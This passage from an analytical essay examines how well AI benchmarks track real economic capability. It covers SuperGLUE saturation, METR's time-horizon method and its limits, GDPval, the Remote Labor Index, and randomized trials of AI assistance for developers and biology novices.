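Early saturation now raises the chance to 67%, although the totals haven't changed. But whether saturation counts as early depends on what people expected. SuperGLUE's designers thought the gaps would be hard to close, so saturation in December 2020 should have surprised them. The Metaculus forecasters had expected a score of 90 by May 2020, so for them it came slightly late.

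The kind of system that did well early also matters. Fine-tuned systems like DeBERTa could have done so even if general models were not a path to transformative AI, so 0.2 is probably too low for the first row's "no path" column. With 0.3, the chance of a path rises only to 57%. Early success with few-shot prompting, which Finnveden had asked about, would be much better evidence.

### Why a saturated test can't separate current models

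The formula used by Ho and colleagues shows why SuperGLUE can no longer help even in this limited way. They put the capability of GPT-4 at 1.60, OpenAI's later reasoning model o1 at 2.28 and GPT-5 at 2.65. On an invented easy test with a difficulty of 0.5 and a slope of 3, the three models would be expected to score 96.4%, 99.5% and 99.8%. A few errors in the answer key would hide the difference between the last two. On a test with the same slope but a difficulty of 2.28, the expected scores would be 12%, 50% and 75%.

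For this reason, Epoch AI calculates a model's mathematics or software index only if the model scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that field. Benchmarks tend to leave the useful range within one to three years, and SuperGLUE did so in about 19 months. Old scores can still help place models from 2019 to 2021 on a longer scale if some of those models also have scores on harder tests.

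## Whether gains on tests become paid work

An adult can answer most SuperGLUE questions in seconds, and nobody would pay for the answers. Since 2025, researchers have built tests from work that takes people hours or days, and run experiments in which people do tasks with and without AI. The table compares SuperGLUE with three of the newer tests, starting with the one furthest from paid work.

| Test | Source of the tasks | Judge | Human comparison | Result |
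|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | Existing language datasets | An answer key | Briefly trained online workers | 90.3 (DeBERTa, January 2021) |
| METR's time horizon | Mostly software tasks chosen for testing | Usually a program | Professionals working against the clock | About 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) |
| GDPval | Professionals' own work in 44 occupations | Other professionals | A professional's version of the same work | About 74% won or tied |
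| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | Human evaluators | The work of a paid freelancer | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |

### The length of task that AI can complete

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposes rating an AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs. This measure excludes the AI's own working time, which is usually several times shorter when the AI succeeds.

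METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its results. One way to write the curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is one hour and β is 1, the model should complete 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

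A model with a 50% chance of success on tasks of that length can still succeed or fail consistently on many of them. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Its results on the rest varied from one attempt to the next.

Time horizons have grown very quickly. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the original GPT-4 (March 2023) at 3.5 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) at one hour and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) at a little over five hours. The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but every 131 days for models since 2023 and every 89 days for models since 2024. Starting from the 12 hours of Claude Opus 4.6, it would reach a working month, about 167 hours, in early 2027 at the fastest of these rates and in early 2028 at the slowest.

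The growth rate is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another, however, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, all the horizons are too long as well, but the doubling time stays the same.

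Multiplying the length of a task by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth less impressive, but it does little to support scepticism about recent progress, because Claude models covered most of the harder range in nine months of 2025.

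METR's bigger problem is that it has been running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its suite take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. The shortage is one reason the margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6 was so wide, as Planned Obsolescence points out. Choices in the analysis also affect results more near the top of the range. When METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March 2026, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

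METR responded in November with tasks that take people far longer and some that are more open-ended. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

The tasks also differ from most jobs. They mainly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they come with complete instructions and a clear standard of success. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

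### Comparing AI with professionals

OpenAI's GDPval covers a much wider range of work. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* lists lawyers, nurses and mechanical engineers among its 44 occupations. According to Artificial Analysis, the 1,320 tasks come from nine industries, and the professionals who helped write them averaged 14 years of experience. A model has to produce something an employer might ask for, such as a report, a diagram or a spreadsheet. Professionals then compare it with a person's version, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call it a tie.

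In September 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons, compared with 38.8% for GPT-5. The best model in OpenAI's later results reached about 74%.

These scores don't mean that AI could do 74% of anybody's job, because each task supplies the relevant files and requires a finished product. The model doesn't have to find out what the client wants or who has the figures. A win rate also leaves out how bad the losses are, and an accountant whose reports were slightly better than a colleague's three times out of four but disastrous the fourth time would probably be fired.

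Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, which ranks models against one another rather than against people. In the latest results, Claude Opus 5.5 has a rating of 1866 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, has 1856. The two are nearly equal, since a ten-point lead means winning about 51% of the time under the usual formula for such ratings.

The ratings also show that a model can improve at mathematics without improving at office work. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra nearly completed the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The same month, Artificial Analysis rated it about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the office tasks, which implies that it would lose about 56% of comparisons with Sol. It took an average of 24 turns per task, against 45 for Sol. It may have stopped working too soon, which would be easier to fix than a lack of ability, but an employer would get worse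 work in either case.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is the closest of these tests to a real market. Mazeika and colleagues collected projects from 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and game development. The projects took professionals over 6,000 hours in total, an average of more than 25 hours each. The Decoder reports that they came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. An agent has to complete the whole project, and evaluators judge whether the result is at least as good as the professional's.

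In October 2025 the best agent managed this on six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. GDPval had come out a month earlier with a top score near 50%, so models of the same generation nearly matched professionals on its tasks but failed almost all of the freelance projects. The most likely reason is that a freelance client needs every part of a large project to be usable, and those parts often include pictures, video or three-dimensional models, while most GDPval tasks end in an ordinary office document.

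Scores then rose quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 4.17%, and by mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. With only 240 projects, the margin of error on 41.3% is about six points either way, which is small compared with the gain of 39 points in just over a year.

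The result for Opus 4.6 shows how badly one test can predict another. METR had estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours. On a curve with β = 1, it should have completed about a third of 25-hour tasks, but it completed one in 24 of these projects. METR's tasks were mostly software, and a program could mark them. The freelance projects included a lot of design work, and people judged the results.

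Whether a 41% success rate is good enough to save money depends on how easily a client can spot the failures. Suppose a freelancer charges $600, an agent's attempt costs $50, and checking the result takes an hour of the client's time, worth $40. If the client hires the freelancer for the 58.7% of tasks that the agent fails, the average cost is $50 + $40 + 0.587 × $600, or about $442, which is $158 less than hiring the freelancer every time. If checking takes ten hours, the average rises to about $802, and it would be better to hire the freelancer from the start.

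### Experiments with people

In all these tests, the AI works alone, but most people use it as an assistant. METR ran the best-known experiment on AI assistance in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers chose 246 tasks, mostly an hour or two long, from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. With the tools of the time, mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 40%).

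The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20%, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

METR puts the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about an hour, so by that measure the model had a reasonable chance of completing many of these tasks alone. But METR compares models with people new to a project, and suggests thinking of a two-hour task as what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. The developers in the trial knew their code far better than a newcomer would, so the AI could help them much less.

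METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but reported in February 2026 that its results were unreliable. More developers had refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who benefited most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured benefit too small. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where the developers had expected AI to save substantial time, and 25% for the developer who seemed to benefit most.

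METR believes that AI was helping developers more by early 2026 than a year before, but *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes it as calling its data "only very weak evidence for the size of this increase". The refusals suggest that the tools had improved, but don't prove it, because developers in the first trial also believed that AI was helping while it slowed them down. Neither trial included models as strong as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra, so we can infer very little about the tools of late 2026 from the 19% slowdown in the first trial.

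In another trial, set in a biology laboratory, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models from mid-2025 or the internet (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but the differences were not statistically significant. Because so few people finished, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, though its results make a very large one unlikely.

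AI made a much bigger difference when novices did biology at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models, none newer than early 2026, raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On one test, which required long answers, novices with and without models did about equally well. AI probably helped less in the laboratory because novices there also had to carry out the instructions, and a chatbot can't supply the manual skill. But the two studies used different tasks, so we can't be certain that this explains the difference.

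### Reliability over many steps

A small gain in accuracy per step can determine whether an agent usually completes a long job. Suppose a job has 100 steps and an agent gets each step right 99% of the time. If its errors are independent and it never corrects one, it will complete the job about 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, it will complete the job about 90% of the time.

Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same idea to time horizons. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, its success rate falls exponentially with the length of the task. Such an agent, if it completes half of one-hour tasks, will complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon will be about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth.

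The first of these ratios fits at least one model fairly well. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives METR's 50% and 80% horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as about 55 and 20 minutes. If the second ratio also holds, a model with a 12-hour horizon is 99% reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes. METR hasn't tested this, because measuring such high reliability would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

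Real agents do correct themselves. If an agent gets 99% of steps right and corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes, its success rate per step rises to 99.9%. Kwa and colleagues thought that greater reliability and better ability to adapt to mistakes were among the main reasons time horizons had grown.

Early errors can also make later ones more likely. *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes experiments in which this happened to models that answered without reasoning first. When it could reason, Qwen3, a Chinese model, stayed relatively accurate even at the hundredth turn. Simply asking a model to think again can make matters worse, because it sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

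### Missing context and work without a mark scheme

An employer can also reject an agent's work even when it passes a test. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that software maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench, a programming benchmark. The changes worked, but they were badly written or broke the project's conventions.

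Tasks from inside AI companies better show how much this matters. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's coding agents perform in its own research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents working alone completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at checking on training runs, but failed 75% of the time on complex code for running trained models.

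A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours is impressive, but the tasks that models can complete 80% of the time are much shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) extended METR's trend using Epoch's capability index and got an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026. This was 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its own work and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes on that work. Much of the gap comes from comparing different models, but when Naam compared similar ones, the ratios were still 33 and 41.

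If OpenAI's agents succeed almost half the time on tasks of two to four hours, Ord's half-life model would predict 80% success on tasks of around an hour, not 12 minutes. So task length can't explain all the failures. Agents probably fail some tasks regardless of length because they lack information a colleague would have.

Some of the tasks may also be impossible, since researchers often try things that turn out not to work. Naam addresses this objection. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. A low 80% horizon is therefore weaker evidence of incompetence than it seems, unless people do much better on the same tasks. Naam is right that the extrapolations shouldn't be taken as predictions about ordinary research work, but the ratios probably exaggerate how far behind the agents are.

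METR's November tasks include some that no program can mark. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to assess. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing good tests is a normal part of AI research, so the models' failure at it casts more doubt on the forecast of fully automated research than a poor score on animation would.

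### How long these tests will stay useful

In October 2025, AI failed 97% of the self-contained freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. This was strong evidence that no AI could yet do most economically important tasks more cheaply than people, since such an AI would be very unlikely to fail so many projects. SuperGLUE provided no such evidence, because DeBERTa beat people on it but could do almost no paid work. A low score on the Remote Labor Index might not rule out Karnofsky's automated scientist, which could speed up research without being able to animate a video.

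High scores will be less informative. If the odds of success on the Remote Labor Index keep growing at their average rate since October 2025, the best agent will reach 90% in about ten months, around September 2027. This is a rough extrapolation like Finnveden's, but based on fewer results, and disagreement between evaluators may keep scores below 90%. Scores could easily reach their ceiling before AI transforms society. The test leaves out nurses, builders and anyone whose work depends on talking to people, and firms would still have to reorganise before the gains showed up in national output.

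METR can in principle keep adding longer tasks, but timing three professionals on one month-long task would take three months of skilled work, and a reliable estimate needs dozens of tasks. Models might double their time horizon again before the timing was finished. GDPval can't measure further improvement against the same professionals once a model wins nearly every comparison. Ranking models against one another avoids this limit but doesn't show how any of them compares with a person.

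Early saturation matters less to anyone who expects AI to transform society by automating its own research. They need a test of AI research to stay hard only until just before that research is automated. METR's judgement tasks are especially useful for this because models were still failing at them in November 2026.

Records of ordinary work could stay useful as a measure of AI progress for longer than any fixed set of tasks. Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, made between April 2025 and June 2026. It asked three AI models how long one experienced engineer would have needed to make each change without AI. If the estimates are right, contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on a small but growing share of the days they worked, which no person could have done alone. However, nobody has checked the estimates by timing an engineer making the same changes.
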